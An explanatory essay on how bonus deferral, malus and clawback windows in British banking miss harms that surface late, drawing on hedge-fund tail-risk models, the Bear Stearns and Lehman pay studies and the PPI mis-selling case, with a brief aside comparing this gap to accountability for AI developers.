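# Harms that surface after bonus deferral and clawback periods end, and the same gap in accountability for AI

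## Deferral, vesting and clawback, and three ways a harm can arrive too late

Banks and large companies usually fix a senior employee's bonus soon after the year ends, before anyone can know how that year's decisions will turn out. A banker who approves a bad loan in June may collect a bonus for it the following March, years before the borrower defaults. To narrow this gap, employers use deferral, which means paying part of a bonus years after awarding it, and clawback, which means recovering pay that the employee already owns. Financial regulators adopted both after the 2008 financial crisis. Britain's two bank supervisors, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), give the reasons in their consultation paper *CP16/24* (2024): bonuses before the crisis rewarded short-term profit, and misconduct or poor risk management often takes time to come to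 light.

Deferral and clawback periods end on dates that everyone involved can look up. The window is the period during which discovering a harm can still lead to a penalty for the person responsible. A harm is late if it surfaces after the window closes. Whether it is late depends on both the window and the discovery lag, which is the time between a decision and the discovery of the harm it caused. A fraud discovered after six years is late if the window is five years, but not if it is seven. Accountability for AI developers can have the same gap, because training, testing and legal liability may each end before a model's harm appears.

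### One bonus, from award to the end of clawback

Consider a banker at a large British bank who approves a property loan in June 2026 and receives, in March 2027, a bonus of £500,000 for the year. The banker is a material risk taker: an employee whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk, and whose pay the regulators therefore control. Under the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration* part, the bank has to defer at least 40% of this bonus over at least four years. It pays £300,000 at once and holds back £200,000, which it will release in four yearly parts. On each release date that part vests, which is to say that it becomes the banker's own. (At least half of the bonus must take the form of shares or similar instruments; the example treats it all as cash.)

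If something goes wrong before part of a bonus vests, the bank can use malus, which cuts deferred pay that the employee does not yet own. After vesting, the bank can use only clawback, which under the British rules remains available for at least seven years from the award.

| Date | What happens | Unvested pay, open to malus | Vested pay, open to clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Bank awards the bonus and pays £300,000 | £200,000 | £300,000 |
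| March 2028 | £50,000 vests | £150,000 | £350,000 |
| March 2029 | £50,000 vests | £100,000 | £400,000 |
| March 2030 | £50,000 vests | £50,000 | £450,000 |
| March 2031 | Last £50,000 vests | £0 | £500,000 |
| March 2034 | Clawback ends | £0 | £0 |

The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), which sets out what the regulator expects of banks, points out that people often use "malus" and "clawback" interchangeably. Under malus, though, the bank still holds the money and pays out less of it, while under clawback it has to get money back from someone who may have left the firm and spent it. Clawback is difficult to enforce, while lowering a bonus that the firm has not yet awarded is relatively straightforward, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB report on legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation* (2024), which summarises a review by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international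 body that coordinates financial regulators.

If investigators find in May 2029 that the banker ignored clear warnings about the borrower, the bank can cancel the £100,000 that has not vested and try to recover some or all of the £400,000 that has. If they find this in 2032, the whole bonus has vested, so the bank can no longer use malus and has to rely on clawback. If they find it in 2035, the bank cannot recover any of the £500,000.

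Even while the window is open, the bank needs a trigger, an event that permits malus or clawback. In a version of the story where the banker did nothing wrong and the bank's risk controls worked, but property prices fell and the division lost heavily, the bank should still reduce the unvested £100,000 in 2029. This is because the PRA Rulebook makes a material downturn in financial performance a trigger for malus. But clawback requires misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management, so the banker keeps the £400,000. A loss of this kind in 2032 would cost the banker nothing, even with two years of the window left. The PRA first proposed to make downturns a trigger for clawback too, but then took them out, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014).

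The National Law Review's *UK PRA Clawbacks* compares the British rules with a US Securities and Exchange Commission plan that has a different trigger. The plan would require clawback after a company corrected a material error in its accounts, whether or not the executive was at fault. A ruinous loan that was correctly reported would not trigger clawback. Two windows of equal length can therefore cover quite different harms, so we can't learn much about who bears the cost by comparing lengths alone.

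The date when clawback starts also matters. Doyle Clayton reports that the PRA first proposed a clawback period of six years from vesting. Under that rule, the banker's last £50,000 would stay recoverable until March 2037 instead of March 2034. The Bank of England acknowledged that counting from the award would shorten clawback for most deferred portions, but hoped it would leave firms freer to adopt longer deferral.

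Closing dates are a little more flexible in practice than the table suggests. The PRA expects banks to freeze vesting while they investigate someone, and a bank that has begun an inquiry can extend a senior manager's clawback to ten years. Banks may also cut a person's later bonuses for an older failure, so a banker still at the firm in 2035 could lose some of those, though not the 2027 bonus, while one who retired in 2027 has no later bonuses to lose. Deferral makes the most difference near the end of a career, as a 2011 article from the Cato Institute shows with a manager who earns one share a year for five years. In the final year, the manager is still owed one share under an ordinary plan, but four under a plan that holds each share back for three years.

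### What a slow failure costs the banker

A simple model puts these pieces together. The penalty that a banker should expect from a project, at the moment of choosing it, is

*expected penalty = chance of failure × chance that someone discovers the failure before the window closes × chance that the firm then acts × pay at risk.*

A banker with 100 of pay at risk can choose between two projects. Each fails 20% of the time, each failure does equal damage, and the firm always acts on what it finds. The projects differ only in how fast failures surface, with 90% of the first project's failures surfacing within the window and 30% of the second's. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 × 100 = 18 for the quick project and 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 × 100 = 6 for the slow one. If both bring the same bonus, the banker is better off choosing the slow project, although the bank and its customers lose just as much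 from it.

The slow project could fail 60% of the time, three times as often as the quick one, before its expected penalty reached 18. Heavier penalties do not remove this discount. Doubling the pay at risk raises the expected penalty to 36 for the quick project and 12 for the slow one, which makes both less attractive but increases the slow one's advantage from 12 to 24. A firm worried about risk in general might welcome that, but one worried about slow risks in particular would do better to raise the 30% chance of catching a slow project's failure in time, by lengthening the window or looking harder while it is open.

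Each term is hard to measure. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that, overall, 70% of adverse outcomes at British firms are discovered within four years, but the banker's choice depends on how that share varies between kinds of risk. The chance that the firm acts is surely below one, since the British rules require only reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount. That chance probably also falls as pay vests and the firm has to switch from malus to clawback, so a harm found in year six would cost the banker less than the same harm found in year two.

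The amount of pay at risk can also shrink. The Cato Institute article predicted that firms would respond to clawback by moving pay from bonuses into salaries, which nobody can claw back, and noted that a market in clawback insurance had already developed. British banks must now make their staff promise not to hedge or insure their bonuses. The model also covers only pay. A banker who fears disgrace or prosecution, or who cares about the customers, has reasons to avoid the slow project even if its harm would surface after 2034.

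Economists have studied the same problem as one of hidden effort. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) models an employee with two tasks: bringing in business, which the employer sees at once, and diligence, which the employer learns about only gradually. Paying early rewards bringing in business well but diligence badly.

Paying a bonus very late makes it a weaker incentive. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) models an employer who cannot see whether an employee chose well and has to judge from signals that arrive over time, such as defaults among a loan officer's loans. Waiting can only add to the evidence, but the employee is more impatient than the employer, so each year of delay makes a promised pound worth less to the employee. If the employee has poor alternatives elsewhere and does not mind risk, the best contract pays on a single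 date, when the evidence is strongest after a discount for impatience. Even a well-designed deferral period may therefore end while some failures are still hidden.

One of their examples shows how an early verdict can mislead. In every period the employee's work either succeeds or fails. A short-term choice succeeds half the time in every period. The choice the employer wants succeeds with probability 1 − ρ^t in period t, where ρ is a number between ½ and 1. If ρ is 0.9, the choice the employer wants is less likely to succeed than the short-term one in each of the first six periods, and more likely from the seventh on. An employer who stopped at period six and only counted successes would tend to reward employees who had made the short-term choice.

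### Incidental lateness, selection and deliberate timing

When a loss comes to light just after a banker's last shares have vested, people often use "timed" to mean three different things. Only one of them involves someone acting with the vesting date in mind.

Lateness is incidental when a harm surfaces late because that kind of harm is slow, and nobody chose it for being slow. A property loan can perform for years and then fail when interest rates rise, regardless of who approved it or how the bank paid them. This explanation would be supported by finding the same discovery lags where no pay window applies, such as in similar loans made before the bank adopted clawback or by colleagues whose pay the rules do not cover. If the mix of quick and slow failures is the same with and without the window, the window has probably not changed what people do.

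Selection means that slow-surfacing risks become more common, whether or not anyone intends it, because only quick-surfacing ones bring a penalty. This can happen when a banker compares an 18% chance of a penalty with a 6% chance and picks the slow project, but it can also happen without anyone doing the calculation. Suppose a bank dismisses everyone it penalises. It has 100 bankers who habitually take on the quick project and 100 who habitually take on the slow one, and none of them has thought about the window. After one round, about 82 of the first group and 94 of the second remain. After five rounds, about 37 and 73 remain. Bankers with the slow habit have gone from half of the staff to about two thirds, and every remaining banker may sincerely believe that a clean record reflects good judgement.

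If selection is occurring, failures that take longer than the window to surface should become more common relative to quicker ones after a bank introduces the window. This change should be larger among staff the window covers than among other staff, and a longer window should shift it to slower failures. Testing this would take a long time because researchers would have to wait for the slow failures to surface.

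The strongest accusation is deliberate timing, where someone knows when the window closes and arranges for the harm to surface later. This requires some control over when the harm surfaces. Our banker might know the date and have that control, for example if he can repeatedly extend a failing borrower's repayment date until April 2034. The Cato Institute article describes a similar motive for timing good news. A drug company's manager holds shares that vest in two years and has a new product worth an expected $10 a share. The manager may prefer to announce it just before the vesting date, to sell the shares before the approval process can go wrong, even though waiting risks letting a competitor in first. Although this is only a thought experiment, it shows that a known date can affect the timing of a decision that should not depend on it.

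Only deliberate timing predicts that discoveries will cluster just after windows close. If lateness is incidental, the number of discoveries should not jump after March 2034. Selection makes late discoveries more common, but it spreads them over the following years, as long as nobody can choose a project's failure date to the month. To test for deliberate timing, a researcher could sort many cases by how long before or after the closing date the harm was discovered, then look for a jump just after that date and a matching shortage in the months before, when the harms that someone held back would have been discovered. The best evidence would come from a rule change. If the closing date moved by two years and the cluster moved with it, a coincidence of the loan cycle would be hard to believe.

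Even if harms cluster just after deferral or clawback periods end, that does not prove that the banker arranged the timing. Bankers may resign once their last shares vest, and their successors may then find existing problems in the files. The firm may also have its own reasons to avoid investigating until a clawback dispute is no longer possible. Distinguishing these explanations requires emails, loan records or testimony about who knew of the problem and when. If there is no cluster, deliberate timing is probably not common, but it could still occur in a few cases, and the lack of a cluster is not evidence for or against selection.

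## Hidden tail risk, and why paying later does not expose it

People can collect bonuses before a harm surfaces even if they don't control when it surfaces or expect it to surface at all. For example, they can take on tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. In most years the loss does not happen, and the income from bearing the risk looks like the result of good judgement. Economists have mainly studied this in hedge funds, which face few trading restrictions and usually charge investors 2% of their money each year plus 20% of any profit. A bank trader whose bonus depends on profit can also earn more by taking on tail risk.

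### A fund that sells disaster insurance

Suppose a manager with no talent for investing runs a fund of £100 million, and safe assets earn nothing. Every January the manager sells insurance against an event that has a 5% chance of happening that year, such as a very steep fall in share prices, and pledges the whole fund to pay the claims. In financial markets, this insurance is sold as options, which are contracts that pay the buyer if a price falls below a set level. If the event happens, the investors lose everything; otherwise, the fund keeps the premiums and the manager does the same the next year.

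A fair premium leaves neither side ahead on average, so £100 million of cover against a 5% risk sells for £5 million. The manager can pledge this £5 million too, sell another £5 million of cover for £250,000, pledge that, and so on. *Incentives in Hedge Funds* (Matsushima, 2010) works through such a chain of sales. In this example, the premiums add up to £5.26 million, or 5.26% of the original fund. In general, if the yearly chance of loss is *p*, the premiums add up to *p*/(1 − *p*) of the original fund.

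| £ million | Quiet year (95%) | Year of the event (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund before the fee | 105.26 | 0 | 100.00 |
| Manager's fee, 20% of the gain | 1.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Left for investors | 104.21 | 0 | 99.00 |

On average, investors gain nothing before the manager's fee and lose £1 million a year to it. But in every quiet year the fund beats safe assets by more than 5%, and investors pay about £1.05 million for what looks like skill.

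Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, imagine a trader who takes a hidden tail risk with $500 million of a bank's money, held in S&P 500 shares. Once a year the trader sells options that oblige the bank to hand over the entire holding if the index falls below a set level by the end of the month, which has a 1-in-20 chance of happening. Otherwise the trader beats the market by about 5%, so the holding gains 15.5% when the market gains 10%, and loses only 5.5% when the market loses 10%. A bonus of 20% of the difference comes to about $5 million a year. None of this is illegal, and after a collapse the trader can say that the chance of it had seemed tiny. The loss alone would not allow a British bank to claw back the bonus.

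Watching the results for longer helps surprisingly little. Noe and Young consider an investor who starts with even odds that a manager is talented, then sees the manager beat the market by 8% every year. The investor assumes that a talented manager would succeed every year, which makes talented and untalented managers as easy to tell apart as possible. An untalented manager can produce the same record for *t* years with probability 1/1.08^*t*, so the investor becomes 95% sure of talent only after about 38 years. By the same calculation, investors in the £100 million fund would need about 57 years, because faking its smaller yearly gain takes less risk each year.

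The manager may be as mistaken as the investors. If 1,000 managers sold this insurance for ten years, about 600 of them would end with a perfect record, and some of those would attribute it to talent. Investors would probably also give them more money to manage. This happens through selection and requires no intention to deceive. Chondrogiannis, Freeman and Vivian, in *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps*, reach a related conclusion from a model in which performance bonuses can give managers a reason to ignore sudden jumps in share prices when making decisions.

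### Rajan's proposal and Young's answer

An obvious remedy is to hold the bonus back until the risk has had time to cause losses. Rajan (2008) argued for this in *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed*, a Financial Times article published while banks were reporting their first large losses on mortgage investments. Investors pay managers for alpha, the return above what they could get by bearing ordinary market risk. Rajan, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued that managers without talent were creating "fake alpha" by taking hidden tail risks. For example, top-rated slices of bundled debt had paid 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more than corporate bonds with the same rating. The extra return was compensation for a small chance of default, but a manager who disclosed only the rating appeared exceptionally skilled.

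Rajan compared such managers to sellers of earthquake insurance, whose judgement nobody can assess until enough time has passed for earthquakes to occur. Firms should therefore keep a significant part of pay in escrow until long after the employee has done the work that earned it.

Young (2008), in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, a letter published within a week, accepted the diagnosis but thought the wait would be impractically long. Young's example was a manager who beats the market by 5% a year, with a 5% risk each year of losing everything, and whose bonus is deferred for ten years. The manager has about a 60% chance of getting through the ten years, and the bonus would then be 20% of a cumulative gain of more than 60%.

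The £100 million fund gives similar figures. Suppose the manager receives nothing until the end of the period and then takes 20% of the whole gain if the fund has survived. The table uses the minimum deferral, minimum clawback and extended clawback periods from the British rules.

| Years until payment | Chance of no loss | Fee if no loss | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | £4.55 million | £3.71 million |
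| 7 | 70% | £8.64 million | £6.03 million |
| 10 | 60% | £13.40 million | £8.03 million |

A manager who took the fee every year, and began each year with £100 million, would average the same totals. Waiting puts more pay at risk, but the apparent gains compound in the meantime, and the two effects cancel out. Deferral works better if the withheld money does not grow. With ten yearly fees of £1.05 million, all forfeited if the event happens within the decade, average pay for a manager who has contributed nothing falls by about a fifth, from £8.03 million to £6.30 million. Impatient managers would also dislike the delay, whether or not they were skilled.

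Each insurance contract expires at the end of its year. A manager who sells cover for one year without a payout, and then holds only safe assets, will keep the bonus however long the firm withholds it. Investors have borne a risk they did not know about and paid for skill that did not exist, but no loss remains to surface. By contrast, a longer deferral period can catch the loss on a property loan that defaults years after a banker approves it. Many real tail risks fall between these two cases. Rajan's bundled debt could default years after a manager bought it, and longer deferral would have caught some of those defaults.

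Some investment banks proposed instead paying bonuses in contingent convertible bonds, which pay interest until the bank gets into trouble and then turn into shares that may be worthless. Noe and Young object that buyers of such bonds demand enough interest to make up for the chance of conversion. If the market prices the bonds fairly, a manager paid in them therefore still earns more on average by making the bank riskier.

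### Imitating a skilled manager

Foster and Young (2010) prove in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no contract can expose hidden tail risk if pay depends only on the history of returns, even if the contract includes postponed bonuses, clawback and outright penalties. The proof assumes that investors cannot see the manager's positions and that even an unskilled manager can buy and sell options at fair prices.

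Suppose a skilled manager reliably turns each £1 into £1.0526 over a year. An unskilled manager can take the same £1 and make a bet that has a 95% chance of paying £1.0526 and otherwise pays nothing. The bet is worth £1 on average, so somebody should be willing to take the other side. If it succeeds, the two managers have identical results, and a contract based on results has to pay them the same. The unskilled manager can then make another bet the next year to match whatever return the skilled one would have earned.

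The chance that the imitation lasts is 1 divided by the total growth that the skilled manager achieves. If the contract can never leave a manager out of pocket, this gives a lower bound:

*mimic's average pay ≥ skilled manager's pay ÷ total growth above the safe return.*

If the skilled manager doubles the investors' money, the mimic's expected pay is at least half the skilled manager's. To reduce that minimum to a tenth, the skilled manager would have to multiply the money tenfold, which takes about 45 years at 5.26% a year. These minimums already assume that a mimic keeps nothing if the imitation ever fails, so even a perfect clawback after the collapse would not lower them.

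The abstract of *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* calls this the "coat-tail effect" and contrasts it with performance measures, some of which managers cannot manipulate. Investors may therefore have a performance measure that resists gaming but no payment scheme that does. The theorem shows what unskilled managers could do but does not establish how many of them do it.

### What a deterrent costs skilled managers

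The remaining possibility is a penalty that leaves the manager out of pocket. In the £100 million fund, the mimic has a 95% chance of collecting £1.05 million. To make the gamble worthless to the mimic, the penalty in the other 5% of cases must be 19 times as large, or £20 million. That is 20% of the investors' loss, just as the fee is 20% of their gain. Few managers could pay £20 million after a collapse, so the contract would have to require them to set the money aside in safe assets beforehand.

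An unskilled manager with £20 million gives up nothing by doing this, because the money would have earned only the safe return anyway. A skilled manager could have earned 5.26% on it, or £1.05 million, which equals the entire fee. Since running the fund also takes effort, the skilled manager would do better to invest the £20 million instead. A smaller penalty would bring skilled managers back, but it would also make the gamble profitable again. Raising the fee doesn't help, because the penalty has to rise in proportion.

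Matsushima proves more generally that, in a single period without a capital gains tax, no fee schedule can attract skilled managers, keep out unskilled ones and leave society better off. A tax changes this result. If the government takes 20% of capital gains and leaves the fee untaxed, the £20 million would have earned the skilled manager only £0.84 million after tax, so running the fund for £1.05 million becomes worthwhile. The mimic still expects to gain nothing. The tax works by making the skilled manager's alternative less profitable, and the manager still needs a large private fortune.

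Investors often want managers to put their own money into the fund. Without a capital gains tax, this deters only people who dislike risk. A mimic who invests £20 million alongside the clients has a 5% chance of losing it and otherwise earns 5.26%, which is a fair bet, and still collects the fee on the clients' money. Matsushima notes that Foster and Young found that such a stake may deter unskilled managers who are risk averse, as most people with £20 million at stake surely are. Matsushima shows that with a capital gains tax, a large enough stake deters even mimics who do not mind risk. The bet is no longer fair, because they pay tax on their gains when it succeeds and get no relief when it fails. At a tax rate of 20%, though, the mimic would have to invest £100 million, as much as the clients, before the tax cancelled out the fee.

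*Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang, 2011) traces the impossibility to the assumption that skilled managers can invest their own savings as profitably as they invest the firm's money. That makes early income much more valuable to them than late income, so they refuse to pay the sum that would screen out mimics. Chassang instead assumes that managers are patient and have no such private investments, and designs a contract that unskilled managers would turn down. The manager pays an entry fee, then earns bonuses only while total profit is above a hurdle. The hurdle rises with the number and size of the manager's bets, slightly faster than luck can be expected to raise total profit.

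In one version of this contract, an unskilled manager would clear the hurdle in at most 0.012 periods on average over a career of any length. For a £100 million fund with a 20% bonus and bets that could lose everything, an entry fee of about £245,000 would then keep mimics out. But a skilled manager who earned £5.26 million a period from positions that could also lose everything would wait almost 19,000 periods for a bonus. Smaller bets would shorten the wait. The hurdle also depends on how much each position could gain or lose, which an investor who sees only returns does not know.

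### Seeing the positions, or moving the pay dates

Foster and Young's own remedy is transparency about managers' positions and strategies, and Young ended the 2008 letter with similar advice. An investor who saw the insurance contracts in January would know that the whole £100 million was at stake, and could judge the danger from the price buyers had paid. The investor could discover the risk without waiting for a loss, so the window would need to last only long enough for someone to read the contracts.

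Hedge funds resist disclosing their strategies because rivals can copy a profitable one and compete the profit away. Disclosure may also reveal less than hoped. Noe and Young point out that borrowing heavily to trade currencies or government debt, or selling insurance against companies' defaults, can carry the same kind of risk as the options in their example while looking much more ordinary.

A bank also needs someone to look for hidden tail risk, and it is expensive to motivate that person with a bonus. Noe and Young compare two employees who would each work hard only if it raised their expected pay by at least £10,000. One is a scientist, who has a 1% chance of making an invention worth £1 billion by working hard and no chance otherwise. A £1 million bonus for the invention is enough to motivate the scientist and costs the firm only £10,000 on average. The other is a risk manager, whose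 hard work removes a 1% chance that a £1 billion bank collapses. The bank can reward only survival, which is 99% likely even if the risk manager does nothing. The bonus for survival therefore also has to be £1 million to make hard work worthwhile, but the bank then pays it every time.

Assuming a typical dislike of risk, the payment falls to about £330,000, still 33 times the burden of the work. Noe and Young conclude that banks should rely less on bonuses and more on a sense of duty to customers and shareholders. They reach this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives, and they do not test whether appeals to duty work.

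Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, leave the positions hidden and change when managers get paid. In their model, managers and investors both learn how skilled a manager is from returns, and investors move their money accordingly. A manager can secretly add gambles that earn nothing on average but may temporarily improve the manager's reputation. In a simplified version of the model, the best such gamble is to sell disaster insurance, mixed with random noise so that investors can't work out what the manager has sold. Managers are more tempted to gamble if they are impatient or have a method that would work with much more money. "Fallen stars", who began well and then disappointed, are especially prone to it.

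In this model, a false reputation eventually fades as the manager's true skill becomes clear, but a fixed pay date may arrive first. Makarov and Plantin propose a contract whose pay dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. It also adjusts the promised payment so that the manager never has a better offer elsewhere and never needs to renegotiate. They show that this contract removes the incentive to gamble. British banks, by contrast, mostly use fixed vesting dates.

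This result is compatible with Foster and Young's because the two models assume different kinds of manager. Foster and Young's unskilled managers know they have no skill and hope to profit before anyone finds out, whereas Makarov and Plantin's are still learning about their own ability and need a reason not to fake skill. The moving dates give them that reason, but they do not give investors a quick way to identify a determined mimic.

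Hedge funds already use a simpler rule based on past performance, the high-water mark, which pays the manager a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak. Makarov and Plantin find that this does not generally stop gambling once investors can add or withdraw money. The rule also does not recover fees already paid if the fund later loses money. In a variant of one of Chassang's examples, a manager who gains £1 million in each of 20 periods and then loses £1 million in each of the next 10 has made £10 million overall but collected fees on £20 million. The rule would have no effect in the insurance fund, because every quiet year brings a new peak until the fund falls to zero.

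### Evidence from real funds

Evidence on hedge funds makes it more plausible that real managers behave like the mimics in these models, but does not prove it. Jiang and Kelly, in *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012), built a measure of tail risk across the whole economy to examine hedge funds' exposure to it. Makarov and Plantin cite their work as showing that a significant number of funds bear such risk. But a fund can bear tail risk openly, with investors who understand it and want to be paid for it, so exposure alone does not show that a manager hid the risk or lacked skill.

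Makarov and Plantin also quote a 2008 report to shareholders in which the Swiss bank UBS said its pay system "did not effectively differentiate" between returns from skill and returns from cheap funding. The report is the bank's own explanation of its losses, and it does not establish what individual traders knew or intended.

*The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2021) tracks hedge funds over 22 years. Contracts set an average performance fee of about 20% of profit, but managers as a group received around 50% of the funds' combined profit over the whole period. This can happen when, for example, one fund gains £10 million and another loses £6 million. The first manager takes a £2 million fee and the second manager refunds nothing, so investors in the two funds together pay half of their £4 million profit in fees.

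Ben-David and colleagues attribute the gap to this asymmetry, to investors who chase past returns, and to managers who close funds that have fallen below their previous peak. Investors do not seem to have fully expected the gap. Managers do keep fees on profits that later losses wipe out, but we cannot tell from the 50% figure how often hidden tail risk is the reason. A fund that secretly sold disaster insurance and a fund that had ordinary bad luck after a few good years would both raise the figure.

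## What bankers kept when losses came late

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose the pay of their chief executive, chief financial officer and three other best-paid executives, who must also report their trades in the company's shares. After the 2008 crisis, researchers used such records to work out whether bank executives had made or lost money from the risks their banks took. Two studies from 2010 seem to contradict each other.

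### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, 2000–2008

The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers bet heavily on bundled debt. Their share prices quadrupled between January 2000 and January 2007, then collapsed within 21 months. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in March 2008, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September. Their chief executives lost hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Richard Fuld of Lehman held 10.8 million shares, which fell in value by $931 million from their peak. James Cayne of Bear Stearns received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million fourteen months earlier. Some commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the risks, because executives with so much to lose must have failed to see them.

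Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked this by adding up what the executives had taken out before the collapse. They followed each bank's top five executives as of 2007, the same ten people throughout, from 2000 to 2008, because a group with changing members would be little help in judging any one person's incentives. They took bonuses from the banks' annual statements to shareholders and share sales from the executives' own filings. If a bank had not disclosed someone's pay for a year, they counted it as zero. They also subtracted what the executives had spent on buying shares or exercising options.

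| $ million, in 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns top five | Lehman top five |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net cash from shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total, excluding salaries | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Neither Bear Stearns nor Lehman recovered any of the bonuses, although the profits behind them had largely vanished. Both banks had cited "record" results when awarding bonuses for 2006. Bear Stearns paid its top executives no bonuses for 2007, but Lehman paid bonuses to its own, partly for "successfully navigating the difficult credit and mortgage market environments".

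The executives made far more by selling shares. Both banks held share awards back for five years, longer than the four-year minimum for the British banker in the earlier example. A newly appointed executive would have had to wait, but most of these ten had been at the top for many years, so each year they could sell an old award as they received a new one. The Bear Stearns team sold 8.1 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still held 6.8 million in 2008. The Lehman team sold 23.5 million and held 18.8 million. These totals exclude one person at each bank who had no reported holdings in 2008.

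Lehman also let some options vest early. Executives who received options in February 2000 were supposed to wait four and a half years to exercise them, but a third became exercisable each time the share price stayed above a set target for long enough. The price passed all three targets within the year. Such a rule shortens the wait during a boom, when hidden risks are least likely to have caused losses.

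The totals also don't show how much the two chief executives' results differed. On this measure Fuld finished about $222 million ahead, while Cayne, who started with shares worth $360 million, finished only $28 million ahead. If Cayne had sold those shares in January 2000 and earned just 1% a year above inflation, he would have gained about $30 million by 2008. So it is hard to argue that, salary aside, he profited from running Bear Stearns in these years. He still did much better than investors who held the bank's shares throughout and lost most of their money.

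### Chief executives who kept their shares

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers more banks over a shorter period. Its sample contains the chief executives of 95 American banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive's shares and options were worth about eight times that year's pay. By the end of 2008, the average chief executive had lost $31.5 million on shares. The median loss was $5.1 million, because a few people with huge holdings raised the average. Options also lost value, and the proportion of older options that were not worth exercising rose from 12% to about 70%.

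A chief executive who saw the crash coming could have avoided most of these losses by selling, but more than 75% of chief executives reported no sales. In most quarters, sales came to only about 2% of holdings, and new share awards roughly replaced the shares sold. The exception was the quarter when Lehman failed, when the chief executives who traded sold almost 10% on average. Executives also have to report contracts that protect them against a fall in the share price without a sale, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for these and found none.

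When Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared the banks with each other, they found that those whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake tended to do worse. When a chief executive's dollar exposure to the share price was one standard deviation higher, the bank's return to shareholders from July 2007 to December 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower. The opposite pattern would be expected if chief executives had taken bad risks because they had too little to lose. Large cash bonuses relative to salary made no clear difference once the comparison allowed for the bank's size and valuation. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives took risks they believed would benefit shareholders, including themselves, and were wrong.

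Even if that is right, a risk that benefits shareholders may harm everyone else. Banks borrow most of the money they invest, so shareholders collect the gains from a gamble while lenders and the deposit insurer bear part of the losses. A large shareholding may therefore give a chief executive more reason to gamble.

### The same fortune, measured from 2000 and from 2006

The two studies mostly agree on the facts but measure from different dates. Fuld lost $931 million measured from the peak of Lehman's share price in February 2007, but gained $222 million measured from the start of 2000. Fahlenbrach and Stulz accept that earlier payouts were large, but focus on what chief executives stood to lose just before the crisis. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the banks had made many of the fatal decisions well before then, while their executives were cashing in shares every year.

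Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treat the two studies as rival explanations of the crisis. The studies differ on whether pay encouraged the risks, but both conclude that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because they kept shares they were free to sell. This is strong evidence against deliberate timing, since an executive who knew when the losses would arrive would have sold as much as possible in 2007.

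But executives can have reason to accept a risk of collapse without expecting one. Suppose a riskier strategy lets an executive cash in an extra $30 million a year but adds a 2% chance each year of wiping out a $900 million stake. The expected loss is $18 million a year, so the executive comes out $12 million a year ahead on average. If the collapse happens, the $900 million loss makes it look as if the executive could never have wanted to take the risk. These numbers are invented, and different ones would make the strategy a bad deal. So we can't tell from the size of the loss whether the gamble was attractive beforehand.

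Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but not that the incentive changed what they did, since people who saw no danger would have behaved the same way without it. The banks may also have selected for executives who took such risks. Both rewarded executives for record results and kept most of them for years, without knowing how much of the success came from risks that had not yet gone wrong.

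A better test would check, across many banks, whether those whose executives had cashed in the most before 2007 did worse. Neither study does this. Bebchuk and colleagues examine only two banks, both of which collapsed, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz compare banks by the size of executives' stakes and bonuses but not by their earlier share sales.

### Payment protection insurance

Misconduct can also stay hidden for years when no financial crash exposes it. British lenders sold payment protection insurance (PPI) alongside loans and credit cards, promising to cover the repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. They sold it to many people who could never have made a successful claim, for example because they were self-employed. Most customers never tried to claim, and those who weren't covered might learn this only when they lost work and did try.

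The PRA and FCA use PPI as an example of a long lag between taking a risk and paying for it. Firms faced fines and redress between 2011 and 2017 for activities that were under way at least a decade earlier. If today's seven-year clawback had applied to a bonus a manager received in early 2001 for the previous year's PPI sales, it would have ended in early 2008, three years before this period of fines and redress began.

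Some of that delay came from disputes rather than from harm that was slow to appear. The charity Citizens Advice formally complained about PPI to the competition authorities in 2005, and the banks fought stricter rules on handling complaints until they lost in court in April 2011. A clawback period keeps running during such a dispute, so a firm that contests its liability for long enough can lose its right to recover bonuses.

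After setting aside £3.2 billion for payment protection insurance (PPI) compensation in 2011, Lloyds Banking Group announced in February 2012 that it would cut its former chief executive Eric Daniels's deferred bonus for 2010 by 40%, or about £580,000. The bank could do this because the bonus had not yet vested. It had paid out the bonuses from the early 2000s long before.

The harm from payment protection insurance (PPI) seems to have surfaced late mainly by coincidence. Customers would have been slow to discover the policies' faults however banks paid their staff. Lenders sold most of the policies before British regulators required clawback, so it is hard to see what deadline anyone could have been trying to outlast. Selection is more plausible than deliberate timing, because a policy that nobody had tried to claim on looked like a successful sale and gave the bank no reason to stop selling.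 But showing selection would require evidence that banks dropped products whose faults surfaced quickly while they continued to sell PPI.

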